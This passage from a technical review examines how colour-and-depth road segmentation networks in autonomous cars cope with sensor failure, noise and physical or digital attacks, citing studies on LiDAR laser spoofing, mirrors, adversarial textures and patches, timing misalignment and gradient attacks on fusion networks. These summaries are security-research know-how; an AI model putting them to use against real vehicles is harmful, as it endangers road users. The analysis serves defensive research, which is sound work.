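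Whether losing depth or the camera is worse therefore depends on the dataset, the source of the depth data and how the network was trained. The DELIVER ranking does not show which loss is worse for a car with stereo depth.

### Partial loss and noise

Liao and colleagues' second test sets a random quarter, half or three quarters of an input to zero. Zeroing a quarter of the depth image alone lowers the five networks' scores by 19 to 23 points, compared with only 4 to 7 points for a quarter of the colour image.

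MAGIC is the most extreme case. It scores 44.0% with a quarter of its depth missing and 42.8% with all of it missing, so the remaining three quarters added only about one point. CMNeXt declines more gradually, from 66.3% with full depth to 47.8%, 38.3%, 30.1% and 22.9% as depth is removed a quarter at a time. MAGIC is 4 points behind CMNeXt when a quarter of the depth is missing but 20 points ahead when all of it is, so the ranking under total failure can differ from the ranking under partial loss, which is milder and probably more common.

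Networks that compute surface normals could be even more sensitive to missing pixels, because each normal depends on neighbouring pixels. If each pixel independently has a 25% chance of being missing, only $0.75^4$, or 32%, of pixels have all four direct neighbours intact. Software would have to fill the holes first, or mark them as invalid so that the network can discount them.

The third test adds two kinds of noise. Gaussian noise shifts every value by a random amount, as electronic noise does. Salt-and-pepper noise sets random pixels to the maximum or minimum value, as dead pixels and transmission errors do. The lowest level combines Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and salt-and-pepper noise in 5% of pixels. The middle level uses 0.2 and 10%, and the highest uses 0.5 and 20%. If values run from 0 to 1, even the lowest level is harsh, since 0.1 is about 25 of a camera's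 255 brightness steps.

| Network | mIoU, low | mIoU, medium | mIoU, high | Road IoU, low | Road IoU, medium | Road IoU, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNeXt | 35.2 | 16.4 | 2.3 | 87.9 | 56.8 | 3.0 |
| GeminiFusion | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| MAGIC | 24.0 | 13.3 | 4.0 | 75.7 | 61.6 | 49.1 |
| MAGIC++ | 33.1 | 18.3 | 8.7 | 91.9 | 78.4 | 68.7 |
| StitchFusion | 24.9 | 17.1 | 9.3 | 79.1 | 68.2 | 51.8 |

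CMNeXt has the best mIoU at the lowest noise level and the worst at the highest. Liao and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on colour, with the camera compensating for the other sensors until it becomes too noisy itself. They attribute GeminiFusion's collapse to its constant exchange of information between sensors, which would spread the noise. Both explanations are plausible, but the test adds noise to all four sensors at once (only salt-and-pepper noise for the event camera), so the effects of camera noise and depth noise can't be separated. Given how much more missing depth affects CMNeXt, noisy depth could equally well be the cause of its decline.

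The damage also occurs on real data. Tan and colleagues repeated the test on MUSES with four of the five networks, leaving out GeminiFusion. At the lowest level, these networks lost 61% to 74% of their score, compared with 47% to 64% on DELIVER.

Noise lowers IoU far less for road than for most other classes, but mIoU barely reflects this because road is only one of 25 classes. Even a fall in road IoU from 95% to zero would lower mIoU by less than 4 points. GeminiFusion is an exception, with a road IoU of 2.5% at the lowest noise level and a sky IoU of 97.7%.

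A mask with a moderate road IoU may also contain a dangerous error. At the highest noise level, MAGIC++ has a road IoU of 68.7%. A mask with that score could miss 31% of the road, or cover all of it plus an extra area 46% as large. Over the same noise range, its pavement IoU falls from 47.6% to 8.1%, but we can't tell from these scores how many pavement pixels it labelled as road.

### An average over random failures

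To turn many test results into one number, Liao and colleagues suppose that each of $n$ sensors fails independently with probability $p$. If $m_S$ is the mIoU when exactly the sensors in the set $S$ work, the expected score is

$$E(p) = \sum_{S \neq \varnothing} p^{\,n-|S|}(1-p)^{|S|}\, m_S.$$

For a network with only colour and depth, this reduces to

$$E(p) = (1-p)^2\, m_{\text{both}} + p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{depth}} + m_{\text{colour}}).$$

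Using the scores from the first table, StitchFusion's expected score at a failure probability of $p = 0.1$ is $0.81 \times 68.22 + 0.09 \times (55.44 + 30.93)$, or about 63.0, while MAGIC's is about 62.6. At $p = 0.3$, MAGIC leads with 53.6 to StitchFusion's 51.6. The two are equal at a failure probability of about 12.6%. Below that, StitchFusion's 2-point lead with both sensors working outweighs MAGIC's better performance when one fails.

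The sum omits the case in which every sensor fails, which is equivalent to scoring it zero. Liao and colleagues then divide the result by $1 - p^n$, the probability that at least one sensor works. In this example, the division raises both scores at $p = 0.3$ by a tenth and keeps their order. Zero is about right as an estimate of accuracy, but at $p = 0.1$ the loss of both sensors lowers StitchFusion's expected score by only 0.7 points, even though a car is most likely to crash when it has no usable input.

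Independence is the weakest assumption. Fog can degrade a camera and a LiDAR together, and a broken cable or power supply can take out both. Zhang and Tan warn that good scores on DELIVER guarantee nothing about such correlated failures. Suppose each sensor still fails with probability $p$, but both fail together with probability $q$ instead of $p^2$. Then

$$E = (1 - 2p + q)\, m_{\text{both}} + (p - q)\,(m_{\text{depth}} + m_{\text{colour}}).$$

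If the two sensors always fail together, $q = p$ and the second term disappears. Only the score with both sensors working then counts, so StitchFusion scores higher at every failure rate. At $p = 0.3$, it would get 47.8 and MAGIC 46.3. MAGIC does better only if the sensors often fail separately, so an engineer would need to measure $q$ before choosing between the two models.

If each sensor fails with probability $p = 0.1$, StitchFusion's expected score is only slightly lower when the failures are simultaneous (61.4) than when they are independent (63.0), but the share of frames without usable input rises from 1% to 10%. The expected score also doesn't reflect how long each failure lasts. A sensor that drops every tenth frame has the same $p$ as one that stops working for six minutes of every hour, but a planner can reuse the previous mask to cover a single lost frame, not a six-minute outage.

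### What this means for road networks

No published study appears to report the road score of a trained SNE-RoadSeg or RoadFormer after zeroing one input or adding sensor noise to it. The closest test uses only cameras. In *Semantically Disentangled Attention for Multi-Camera Road Segmentation under Missing Camera Conditions*, John and Chung (2026) segment the road for autonomous racing with one of several cameras removed. Their network substitutes a learned image for the missing one and receives a flag for each camera that is present. They report that road IoU improves over earlier methods, consistently for the available cameras and substantially for the missing one. Other cameras can replace some of what a lost camera recorded, but they don't measure depth directly.

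Losing a sensor may reduce accuracy less on road than on whole scenes. In *Modular Sensor Fusion for Semantic Segmentation* (2018), separate colour and depth networks reached road IoUs of 91.5% and 91.8% on Cityscapes, and averaging their outputs gave 92.6%. The depth network matched the colour network on road even though its depth came from noisy stereo images. A system that detected a dead sensor and used only the other network would have lost about one percentage point of road IoU.

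The gap was larger on Fan and colleagues' simulated roads, where colour alone scored 10 points below fusion. Both sets of figures come from networks trained separately for each input, so they are closer to a best case than to a forecast for a fusion network that suddenly loses an input. CMNeXt's fall from 57% to 22.5% shows how large the difference between those two situations can be.

Zeroing the depth is not a well-defined test for SNE-RoadSeg, because the method divides one by depth, which is undefined at zero. Replacing the lost depth image with a constant distance doesn't help, because the formula for the third component of the surface normal then becomes zero divided by zero. The network's input depends on how the code handles these cases, so a tester would have to say whether the depth or the computed normals were set to zero.

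An image of zeros is also one of the easiest faults to catch, since a few lines of code can detect it and switch to a colour-only network. Plausible but wrong data are harder to notice and may do more harm. When Jaganathan and Vela gave DFormer the brightness of the colour image as if it were depth, its score fell to 25.4%, compared with 41.7% when it was given zeros, although GeminiFusion's score barely changed. A depth sensor that freezes and keeps sending its last image would pass a check for missing data. After one second in a vehicle moving at 10 m/s, every stationary object ahead would be 10 metres closer than that image indicates.

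## How can an attacker corrupt a camera or depth sensor?

A sensor-level attack changes what a sensor measures or delivers without altering the segmentation model. Most of these attacks work from outside the car, using a roadside laser, a mirror, a painted vehicle or a patch on the asphalt. Timing attacks are the exception because they require access to the car's internal network.

| Attack | Input it corrupts | What the attacker needs | Task in the tests |
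|---|---|---|---|
| Laser pulses | LiDAR depth | A clear view of the sensor | Object detection, localisation |
| Mirrors | LiDAR depth | A place beside or on the route | LiDAR ground segmentation, object detection |
| Vehicle texture | Stereo depth | A vehicle to cover, and the stereo network | Depth estimation, planning |
| Road marking | Single-camera depth | The road surface, and the depth network | Depth estimation |
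| Fake manhole cover | Colour and single-camera depth | The road surface, and both networks | Colour segmentation, depth estimation |
| False timing | Either input or both | The car's internal network | Object detection and tracking |

No published work appears to have tested any of these attacks on a network that segments the road from colour and depth together. The manhole cover attack comes closest for colour, because one of the models it targets labels road pixels, and the mirror attack comes closest for depth. For the other attacks, any effect on a road mask is inferred from changes in the depth image.

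### Adding and erasing LiDAR points with light

A LiDAR can register other light as the return of its own pulses. Someone with a laser near the road can send pulses that create points for an object that isn't there (injection), or mask the real returns so that an object leaves no points (removal). Neither attack requires access to the car or its networks. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the attacker can recognise the sensor model and knows the route, which is realistic for an autonomous bus.

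The number of fake LiDAR points that attackers can inject rose from 140 in a 2020 study to 4,200 in 2023 and 16,000 in 2025, according to *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 attack used electromagnetic interference instead of light. Nagata and colleagues cite a laser attack that controls 99% of the points across 83 degrees, about 7,000 points per scan, and a removal attack that erases almost everything across 80 degrees. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) lists randomised pulse timing and pulse "fingerprinting" among the security features of newer LiDARs. These should make it harder to produce a convincing false echo, but the removal attack also works on state-of-the-art sensors.

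A removal attack that covers 80 degrees and is centred on the road ahead would leave a road network's depth image almost empty, because KITTI's camera covers about 81 degrees. This would amount to the total loss of depth described in the previous section, except that an attacker chooses when it happens.

A narrower attack could be harder to notice. A 20-degree sector in the middle of the KITTI image is about 250 pixels wide, a fifth of the image's width. Interpolation would fill in the missing depth from the sector's edges. If there is open road on both sides of a hidden car, the filled-in area may well be a flat surface with vertical normals, like road.

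*ATLAS* measures the effect on object detection. Zhang and colleagues simulated both attacks on 195 drives from the Waymo Open Dataset, switching them on and off every 3.2 seconds. For injection, they copied the LiDAR points of real vehicles into other scenes. An injection succeeded if the detector drew a box overlapping the phantom vehicle with an IoU of at least 70%, and a removal succeeded if no box overlapped the hidden vehicle that well. The table shows success rates for four of their nine detectors. The injection column is for a stationary phantom of 500 to 1,000 points.

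| Detector | Input | Injection | Removal, 20° | Removal, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | LiDAR, 1 frame | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | Camera and LiDAR | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| MSF-8f | LiDAR, 8 frames | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | LiDAR, 32 frames | 50% | 99% | 50% |

LoGoNet, the only fusion network in the benchmark, gained little from its camera. Although the attacks did not alter the camera images, LoGoNet missed every hidden vehicle when points were removed from a 20-degree sector. The wider attack succeeds less often because it erases about 90% of the points in its sector instead of all of them.

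These removal rates probably overstate the danger. A box that LoGoNet placed on the right car but a metre too far away could count as a miss. The rates also cover only frames in which the simulated attack fired, but a real device sometimes fails to synchronise with the sensor.

Detectors that resisted removal better were generally more vulnerable to injection. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a common training method that provides more examples by pasting the points of recorded objects into other scenes, which is nearly what an injection attack does. The explanation is plausible, but their experiment tested it only indirectly, by adding a memory module to one detector. Training the same detector with and without the pasted objects would be a more direct test.

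LiDAR attacks can also corrupt a car's estimate of its own position. In Nagata and colleagues' tests on a moving vehicle, a roadside laser caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in three localisation algorithms. They assumed that the vehicle had no satellite positioning or motion sensors to correct the error. A road mask does not depend on the car's position, but a planner that combines the mask with a stored map would put the road in the wrong place.

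### Mirrors that continue the road

Mirrors can add or remove LiDAR points without any electronics. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested about $60 worth of mirrors against a real car with a LiDAR on its roof. They placed a traffic cone 4 metres ahead of the stationary car and stood a 60-by-40-centimetre mirror in front of the cone. The cone disappeared from the LiDAR data at all four mirror angles.

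The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. Its ground segmentation algorithm classified the reflected points as a continuous drivable surface, and its map showed free space where the cone stood. This is the closest published result to an attack that makes a road mask cover an obstacle, although the algorithm classifies LiDAR points and uses no colour image.

The reflection is convincing because the LiDAR points it produces have the same depth and surface normals as an empty road. An upright mirror on a flat road reflects the asphalt in front of it. If a laser pulse travels a distance $a$ to the mirror and then $b$ to the asphalt, and returns the same way, the LiDAR records a point at distance $a+b$ in the direction of the mirror. Reflection in an upright mirror doesn't change a point's height, so the false point lies on the road plane behind the mirror, where the pulse would have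 landed if neither the mirror nor the cone had been there.

Yahia and colleagues suggest comparing LiDAR with a camera to expose such conflicts. This comparison works only if the camera can see the cone. A camera mounted near the LiDAR would face the same mirror and capture reflected asphalt or sky where the cone should be. Stereo matching would also measure the distance to the reflection. The mirror's edges might still reveal the attack, but it could corrupt both inputs of a fusion network at once.

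Mirrors can also create false obstacles by reflecting a nearby object so that it appears in the car's path. With two mirror tiles at a junction, Autoware detected an unknown object. With four, it detected a car with 65% confidence, and with six, 74%. When Autoware drove the car at 8 km/h, the car stopped for the false obstacle in every successful attack. The corresponding error in a road mask would be to label open road as blocked. All these tests took place at low speed on a closed site, mostly in clear, dry weather.

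### Textures that mislead stereo matching

A suitable pattern can make a stereo network match the wrong points in its two images and so miscalculate distance. Earlier attacks used flat patches, which lose much of their effect when two cameras view them from slightly different positions. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, instead covered an entire vehicle with an optimised texture, intended to make the network estimate the same depth for the vehicle as for its background.

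Zhao and colleagues tested the texture on five stereo networks in the CARLA simulator. With ordinary paint, between 57% and 79% of the vehicle's pixels had a depth clearly different from the background. The texture lowered that to between 6% and 8%, whereas two earlier patch attacks lowered it only to between 41% and 61%. When the results were passed to the planner of Apollo, Baidu's open driving platform, the simulated car hit the textured vehicle in 62% to 76% of runs and never hit the vehicle with ordinary paint.

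The physical evidence is more limited. It comes from a sedan printed at 1:30 scale, covered with the texture, and photographed with two phones. Between 7% and 10% of the car's pixels still stood out from the background, compared with 40% to 56% for the ordinary model. This supports the claim that the texture still works when printed and seen in real light, but the test included neither a full-sized car nor an automotive stereo camera.

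The attacker has to cover a whole vehicle with a texture optimised against a stereo network, though not necessarily the victim's. A texture optimised for PSMNet left 9% of the vehicle's pixels standing out on GA-Net, a similar network, and 13% on RAFT-Stereo, which works differently.

It is hard to predict how a road network that uses surface normals would respond to this depth image, because the optimisation matches the average depth of the vehicle's upper and lower halves to their surroundings. To produce a normal like the road's, the depth must also change correctly from one row to the next, which matching the averages does not guarantee. The colour image would still show a strangely painted car, unless the attacker also optimised the texture against the colour half of the network.

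### Road markings that make obstacles look distant

A network that estimates depth from a single image relies on cues such as perspective, and the road provides many of them. In 2024, Liu, Wu and colleagues examined eight such networks in *Beware of Road Markings* and found that the estimated distance of an obstacle depended strongly on the road in front of it. They then designed patches that resemble ordinary road markings. Since the patch lies on the road, it can change the estimated distance of any car or pedestrian that appears beyond it.

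On average, the patches increased the estimated distance by 151%, so an obstacle 12 metres away would appear 30 metres away. The increase ranged from 31% for one network to 449% for another, with a median close to 100%, which would put the obstacle at about 24 metres. These conversions assume that the system keeps the same scale when it turns the networks' relative depths into metres.

Most of the evidence comes from KITTI photographs into which Liu and colleagues pasted both the patches and the obstacles. They also printed a road and a patch at 1:50 scale and placed a model car behind the patch. The one network they tested with this model overestimated the car's distance by 109% on average. The attacker needs complete knowledge of the victim's depth network, because patches made for one network had almost no effect on others.

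This attack might affect the road mask less than the planner. If the patch multiplies every depth on an obstacle by the same factor, the error cancels in the surface normals, like the scale errors described earlier, and only the planner is affected. Liu and colleagues tried to spread the change evenly over each obstacle, but in practice the change won't be perfectly uniform, and the depth at the obstacle's edges would still change.

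### One patch against colour and depth

The core assumption of fusion, according to Guesmi and Shafique, is that at least one sensor stays reliable under most conditions. This assumption is especially weak when one camera supplies both the colour image and the estimated depth. Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) attacked such a system in *Adversarial Manhole*.

An attacker can optimise a patch to look like a manhole cover, make the road beneath it appear very close, and stop a colour segmentation network from labelling it as road. In a test on CARLA images, the network changed its label for 96% of the patch pixels it had previously labelled as road. Depth estimates on the patch were wrong by 43% on average, and the error spread across an area more than twice the size of the patch. Ordinary manhole covers changed depth by only 3% and did not affect the segmentation.

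A patch optimised against both the segmentation and depth networks did about as much damage to each as a patch optimised for that network alone. Patches optimised for only one network had little or no effect on the other. Suryanto and colleagues repeated the attack on nine pairs of networks, making a new patch for each pair. The attack's success rate on segmentation ranged from 94% to 99%, and the depth error ranged from 24% to 43%. They did not report whether a patch made for one pair works on another.

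If both inputs lead to the same wrong answer, changing their weights can't correct it. Suppose a system averages the predictions of a colour network and a depth network, with road probabilities $p_c$ and $p_d$ and any weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$p = w\,p_c + (1-w)\,p_d.$$

The weighted average always lies between the two predictions. If the patch lowers them to 0.1 and 0.2, the average stays below 0.5 for any choice of $w$. However, Suryanto and colleagues attacked two separate networks and did not feed the false depth into a road segmentation network. Such a network might still classify the patch as road if the patch's surface normals remained vertical.

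The attack also worked only at very short range. In a simulated approach, the patch began to affect depth at 2.4 metres and segmentation at 2.2 metres. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 2.2 metres in 0.22 seconds, less than the 0.3-second reaction time used in the earlier braking example. KITTI's road scoring area begins at 6 metres, so the error would not affect the benchmark score. The car would probably brake suddenly, because the patch makes clear road look blocked. A patch that hid an obstacle from both networks would be more dangerous, but this study did not test one.

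An attacker may also change pixel values directly inside the car, without having to make a pattern that survives printing and changes of viewpoint. The next section covers pixel changes optimised to attack fusion networks.

### Genuine data from the wrong moment

A timing attack pairs camera images with the wrong LiDAR scans without changing any sensor values. Cameras and LiDARs record at different moments, so the fusion computer has to match each image with a scan. It usually chooses the scan with the closest timestamp and accepts the pair if the difference is below a set tolerance. This check doesn't compare the contents, so an attacker can get an old scan accepted by giving it a recent timestamp.

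*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes a temporal misalignment attack called DejaVu. The attacker needs access to the car's internal network, for example through its diagnostic port, a remote software exploit or a compromised supplier. The attacker can then disturb the shared clock, alter timestamps, or impersonate a sensor and replay its old data.

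Delaying the LiDAR harms detection far more than delaying the camera. On KITTI, delaying the LiDAR by one frame, about 0.1 seconds, cut the fusion detector MVXNet's average precision for cars from 84.1 to 9.7. Delaying the camera had almost no effect. BEVFusion, a newer detector tested on the nuScenes dataset, fell from 88.8 to 30.5 with the LiDAR one frame late, and to 9.6 with both sensors one frame late.

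For object tracking, the camera mattered more. A three-frame camera delay reduced one tracker's accuracy score for cars by 73%. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames reduced it by only 1.4%, so this tracker depends heavily on the two inputs matching in time. The equal delay is still unsafe, because the whole scene is then half a second old.

Part of MVXNet's collapse comes from how detection is scored. At 15 m/s, a delay of 0.1 seconds displaces stationary objects by 1.5 metres. For a box around a 4.5-metre car, a shift of $s$ metres along its length gives an IoU of $(4.5-s)/(4.5+s)$. KITTI normally requires an IoU of 70% for cars, and a shift of 0.8 metres already brings it below that. Boxes that are 1.5 metres out of place therefore count as errors, even if the detector has found every car.

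On a straight, level road, delaying the depth image has no visible effect on the road mask until something in the scene varies along the car's path. A depth image taken 1.5 metres further back looks the same as the current one because each pixel row below the horizon still corresponds to the same distance. The surface normals and any kerb parallel to the car's path also look the same.

Suppose a parked car is 10 metres ahead, but the delayed depth image still shows it 11.5 metres away. With the focal length and camera height used earlier, the car's lower edge lies about 15 rows too high in the depth image. In those rows, the colour image shows the bottom of the car while the depth image shows open road. If the network follows the depth, its road mask will cover the last 1.5 metres of road in front of the car and the lowest part of the car in the picture. The mismatch shrinks to about 4 rows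 at 20 metres and 1 row at 40 metres, so it is largest when the approaching vehicle has the least room to stop.

Turning also displaces distant parts of the scene. A car turning at 20 degrees per second rotates 2 degrees in 0.1 seconds. Near the middle of the image, this shifts the delayed depth sideways by about 25 pixels at every distance, which is 0.7 metres for a kerb 20 metres away.

Shahriar and colleagues tested the detectors and the tracker on recorded data, demonstrated the timing fault on a small network of computers, and ran the full attack on Autoware in simulation, where it caused a collision and needless braking. They did not test it on a real vehicle or on road segmentation. A standard road score might not reveal the problem. The car-sized patch in the earlier calculation still left an F-score of 99% on KITTI Road, and a false strip 1.5 metres long and as wide as a car is only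 a third of that size.

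## Does attacking one sensor defeat a fused network?

Some researchers expect a fusion network to survive an attack on one input because the intact sensor should outweigh the attacked one. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) takes this view of detectors that combine colour and thermal cameras, arguing that a pattern made for one type of camera does not work on the other and so can't defeat a detector that uses both. Others expect each added sensor to give the attacker another input to target, so that the network is only as robust as its most vulnerable input.

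A simple model shows how both can be right. Suppose a network labels a pixel correctly as long as a score stays above zero, and that the score is the sum of a colour part $m_c$ and a depth part $m_d$. If the attacker can change each colour value by at most $\varepsilon$, and value $i$ affects the score with weight $w_i$, the label survives every such attack as long as

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| < m_c + m_d.$$

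A colour-only network with the same weights would withstand the attack only while the left side stays below $m_c$. Intact depth raises this limit but does not remove it, because the depth part is fixed while the damage to the colour part keeps growing with $\varepsilon$.

An experiment can compare an attacked fusion network with two single-sensor networks. Comparing it with a network that uses only the attacked sensor, under the same attack, shows whether fusion helped at all. Comparing it with a network that uses only the intact sensor shows how much of the remaining good information the fusion network failed to use. The fusion network can perform better than the first network and still perform much worse than the second.

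### Gradient attacks on segmentation

The earliest segmentation evidence comes from colour and thermal images. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, used two standard white-box attacks. Both start from the gradient, which measures how the network's error changes when each input value changes slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every value by the full allowance in whichever direction increases the error:

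$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x,z),\,y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$. It recalculates the gradient each time and cuts any change that exceeds the allowance back to $\varepsilon$:

$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta,z),\,y)\big)\Big).$$

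PGD usually does more damage because the gradient changes along the way.

Yu and colleagues attacked MFNet, a network for whole-scene segmentation, and found it vulnerable even when they altered only one of its two inputs. They conclude that such networks do not fully use the second sensor as a defence.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks* (Deoli, Vierling and Kumar, 2024) measures how much attacks reduce the accuracy of two camera-only networks, U-Net and LinkNet, which segment off-road scenes into ten classes. Both reached an IoU of 69% on undamaged validation images. Under PGD, U-Net scored 39% and LinkNet 58% on the test images. The validation and test images differ, so the drops are approximate, but networks with equal accuracy on undamaged images can clearly differ in robustness.

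Such figures may also be too optimistic. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) retested well-known "robust" segmentation networks with stronger attacks. Most were far more sensitive than earlier tests had suggested. Small objects were often easy to attack even when large ones resisted, and the usual scores did not show this, just as a road score can be high even when a car is mislabelled.

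### Small changes to colour or LiDAR

The best evidence that fusion helps comes from object detection. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) built colour-only, LiDAR-only, early-fusion and late-fusion versions of the detector YOLOv4. They converted the LiDAR points into a dense depth image, so the inputs resemble those of a road segmentation network. On undamaged Waymo images, mean average precision was 36.1% for early fusion, 35.0% for late fusion, 32.2% for colour alone and 23.8% for LiDAR alone.

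They then used PGD either to change pixel colours or to shift LiDAR points in space, across the whole scene or only inside the boxes around cars. In all four cases, the fusion networks scored higher than the single-sensor network under the same attack. The benefit was among the largest when the attack covered the whole colour image. Early fusion also did much better than late fusion under that attack, which is surprising because early fusion mixes the bad input into every later feature. When the changes to the whole image were very large, every network performed badly, as the simple model predicts.

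The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. It often made these fusion networks perform worse. Training the early-fusion network against whole-image attacks lowered its score on undamaged images from 36.1% to 20.0%. It also made the network less robust to all but the strongest whole-image attacks, and much less robust to LiDAR attacks, which the training had not included. Training against LiDAR attacks generally made the networks less robust to image attacks, though less severely.

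A plausible reason for this cross-sensor harm is that training against colour attacks makes the network rely more on depth. In the formula above, the weights on depth values would be larger, so the same change in depth would do more damage. This shift doesn't explain why resistance to colour attacks also fell, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They say the network adapted to an unrealistically strong attacker and drew boxes much larger than the cars.

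Training with attacks on both sensors worked better, but the gains were modest, and late fusion still resisted image attacks less well than before the training. The drop in score on undamaged inputs also varied between datasets. On KITTI, training against whole-image attacks lowered early fusion's score only from 47.8% to 41.1%. Both test sets were small, with 202 frames from Waymo and 118 from KITTI, so small differences between the networks mean little.

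### Patches that only the camera sees

In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six camera-LiDAR networks for 3D object detection through the camera alone. They chose the camera because patches are cheap and because LiDAR contributes more to this task, which makes the attack a hard test of whether the intact sensor can outweigh the attacked one. They used data from real drives in the nuScenes dataset.

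One attack placed an optimised patch on a target object in the images and left the LiDAR data unchanged. Average confidence in the target across six fused networks fell from 0.728 to 0.156, a drop of 79%, with individual drops ranging from 69% to 89%. For BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, confidence fell from 0.955 to 0.095, or 90%. Fusion therefore helped slightly, but the intact LiDAR data did not prevent most of the loss. These figures measure confidence, so the number of missed objects would depend on the detector's cut-off.

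Another attack placed the patch on the road to hide any nearby objects. It barely affected four of the six fusion networks or the camera-only BEVFormer. The other two fusion networks are both called BEVFusion but were developed by different groups. Mean average precision fell from 88.6% to 55.3% for one and from 82.4% to 35.3% for the other. The latter scored well below BEVFormer, which scored 51.4% under its own road patch. For that fusion network, adding a LiDAR created a weakness that the camera-only detector lacked.

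Both vulnerable networks arrange camera and LiDAR features on a shared top-down grid before joining them, and the other four do not. Two networks are too few to prove that this design is the cause. But *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem in which an attack can exploit the projection of image features into 3D to create false objects in distant places.

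Cheng and colleagues also ran a limited test of a printed patch. They photographed pedestrians near it and replaced the front camera images in 30 frames with these photographs, keeping the original LiDAR data. Average confidence fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

### One bad input among three

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) provide the comparison with intact sensors in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*. They trained detectors on KITTI with three inputs, a colour image and two depth images, one from LiDAR and one from stereo. They attacked one input with ten iterations of projected gradient descent (PGD), changing each value by up to 16 on a 256-level scale. The table shows average precision for cars.

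| Attacked input | Ordinary fusion | Trained without that input | Odd-one-out fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | – | 90.6% |
| Colour | 14.3% | 90.4% | 85.1% |
| LiDAR depth | 1.6% | 93.2% | 87.8% |
| Stereo depth | 3.6% | 92.8% | 89.8% |

With one of three inputs under attack, ordinary fusion almost stopped detecting cars, even though the other two inputs alone were enough to score more than 90%. *Adversarial Robustness in RGB-Skeleton Action Recognition* (2024) reports the same pattern in networks that recognise human actions from video and body-joint positions. With one input under attack, these networks did worse than a network that used only the clean input.

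Yang and colleagues also tried averaging the outputs of three separate networks, but this version still fell from 93.6% to between 3% and 13%. It averages raw scores before the final layer converts them into probabilities, so one extreme score can outweigh two moderate ones. Averaging probabilities instead would limit each sensor's influence, as in the earlier example of a parked car.

These results look much worse than those of Wang and colleagues, but the attacks differ. Yang and colleagues allowed colour changes of 16 steps, while Wang and colleagues used 2 steps in their adversarial training. Yang and colleagues also changed the depth image directly, whereas Wang and colleagues moved LiDAR points before projection and interpolation, which they note partly smooth out such changes. The two studies suggest that an intact sensor helps against small changes and that ordinary fusion fails against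 larger ones.

Odd-one-out fusion adds a small network that compares the features from all the inputs. For three inputs, it outputs four probabilities: one for each input being the corrupted one, and one for all three being clean. The system also fuses the features in four ways, once using all the inputs and once leaving out each input in turn. It then mixes the four results, using the probabilities as weights. If the probability that LiDAR depth is corrupted is close to 1, nearly all the weight goes to the fusion of colour and stereo depth.

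Yang and colleagues trained the comparison network and the fusion layers on attacked examples but left the feature extractors unchanged, so only 3.3% of the parameters needed training. On KITTI, the comparison network identified the attacked input in 94% to 98% of cases. The attacks in the table were optimised against the complete defended system. The defence lowered average precision for cars on undamaged images by about 3 points.

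### Why two inputs can't settle a disagreement

Yang and colleagues designed and tested their defence for three or more inputs. A road network with only colour and depth has a more basic problem. Suppose that each input, when intact, correctly indicates whether a pixel is road, and that an attacker has reversed at most one of them. If colour indicates road and depth indicates an obstacle, there are two possible explanations:

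- The pixel is road, and the attacker changed the depth.
- The pixel is an obstacle, and the attacker changed the colour.

The network receives the same pair of conflicting signals whether the camera or the depth sensor was attacked, so any fixed rule for choosing between them is wrong in one of those cases. With a third independent input, the two intact ones agree, and the network can identify the attacked one. Similarly, in error-correcting codes, sending a bit twice lets the receiver detect one error, but correcting it takes three copies.

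A disagreement between colour and depth does not by itself show which sensor to trust. Real inputs contain more than one bit per pixel, so an attacked image may look abnormal in itself, and an engineer may know that one sensor is harder to attack. Either clue can indicate which sensor to trust. Colour and depth also disagree without any attack. For example, a lawn level with the road differs from it in colour but not in height. A system that treats every disagreement as an attack would therefore raise many false alarms.

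The three inputs are not always independent. Yang and colleagues changed the colour image and the stereo depth separately in software, but on a real car one corrupted camera could affect both. If the two errors were consistent with each other, the intact LiDAR would be the input that differed from the other two.

Designers of a system with separate colour and depth networks can still choose which error to risk. The system could label a pixel as road only if both networks do. Then an attack on one sensor can't make the system label an obstacle as road, provided the other network is right. But an attacker can still make open road look blocked by fooling just one network. The rule also misses more road when nothing is wrong. If each network independently misses 3% of the road, the combination misses about 6%. Keeping the networks separate also gives up the detailed mixing of features that makes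 middle fusion accurate.

An attacker may also be able to avoid making the sensors disagree. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that simple LiDAR spoofing succeeded less than 1% of the time against some fusion algorithms. It then introduced the "frustum attack", which places false points along the camera's line of sight to a real vehicle. The camera image shows the vehicle's direction but does not measure its distance, so it does not clearly contradict the false points. This attack compromised all eight algorithms tested, including the fusion ones. An attacker can also target both sensors at once, as in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), where specially shaped objects escaped detection in over 91% of cases.

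### Is colour or depth the weaker input?

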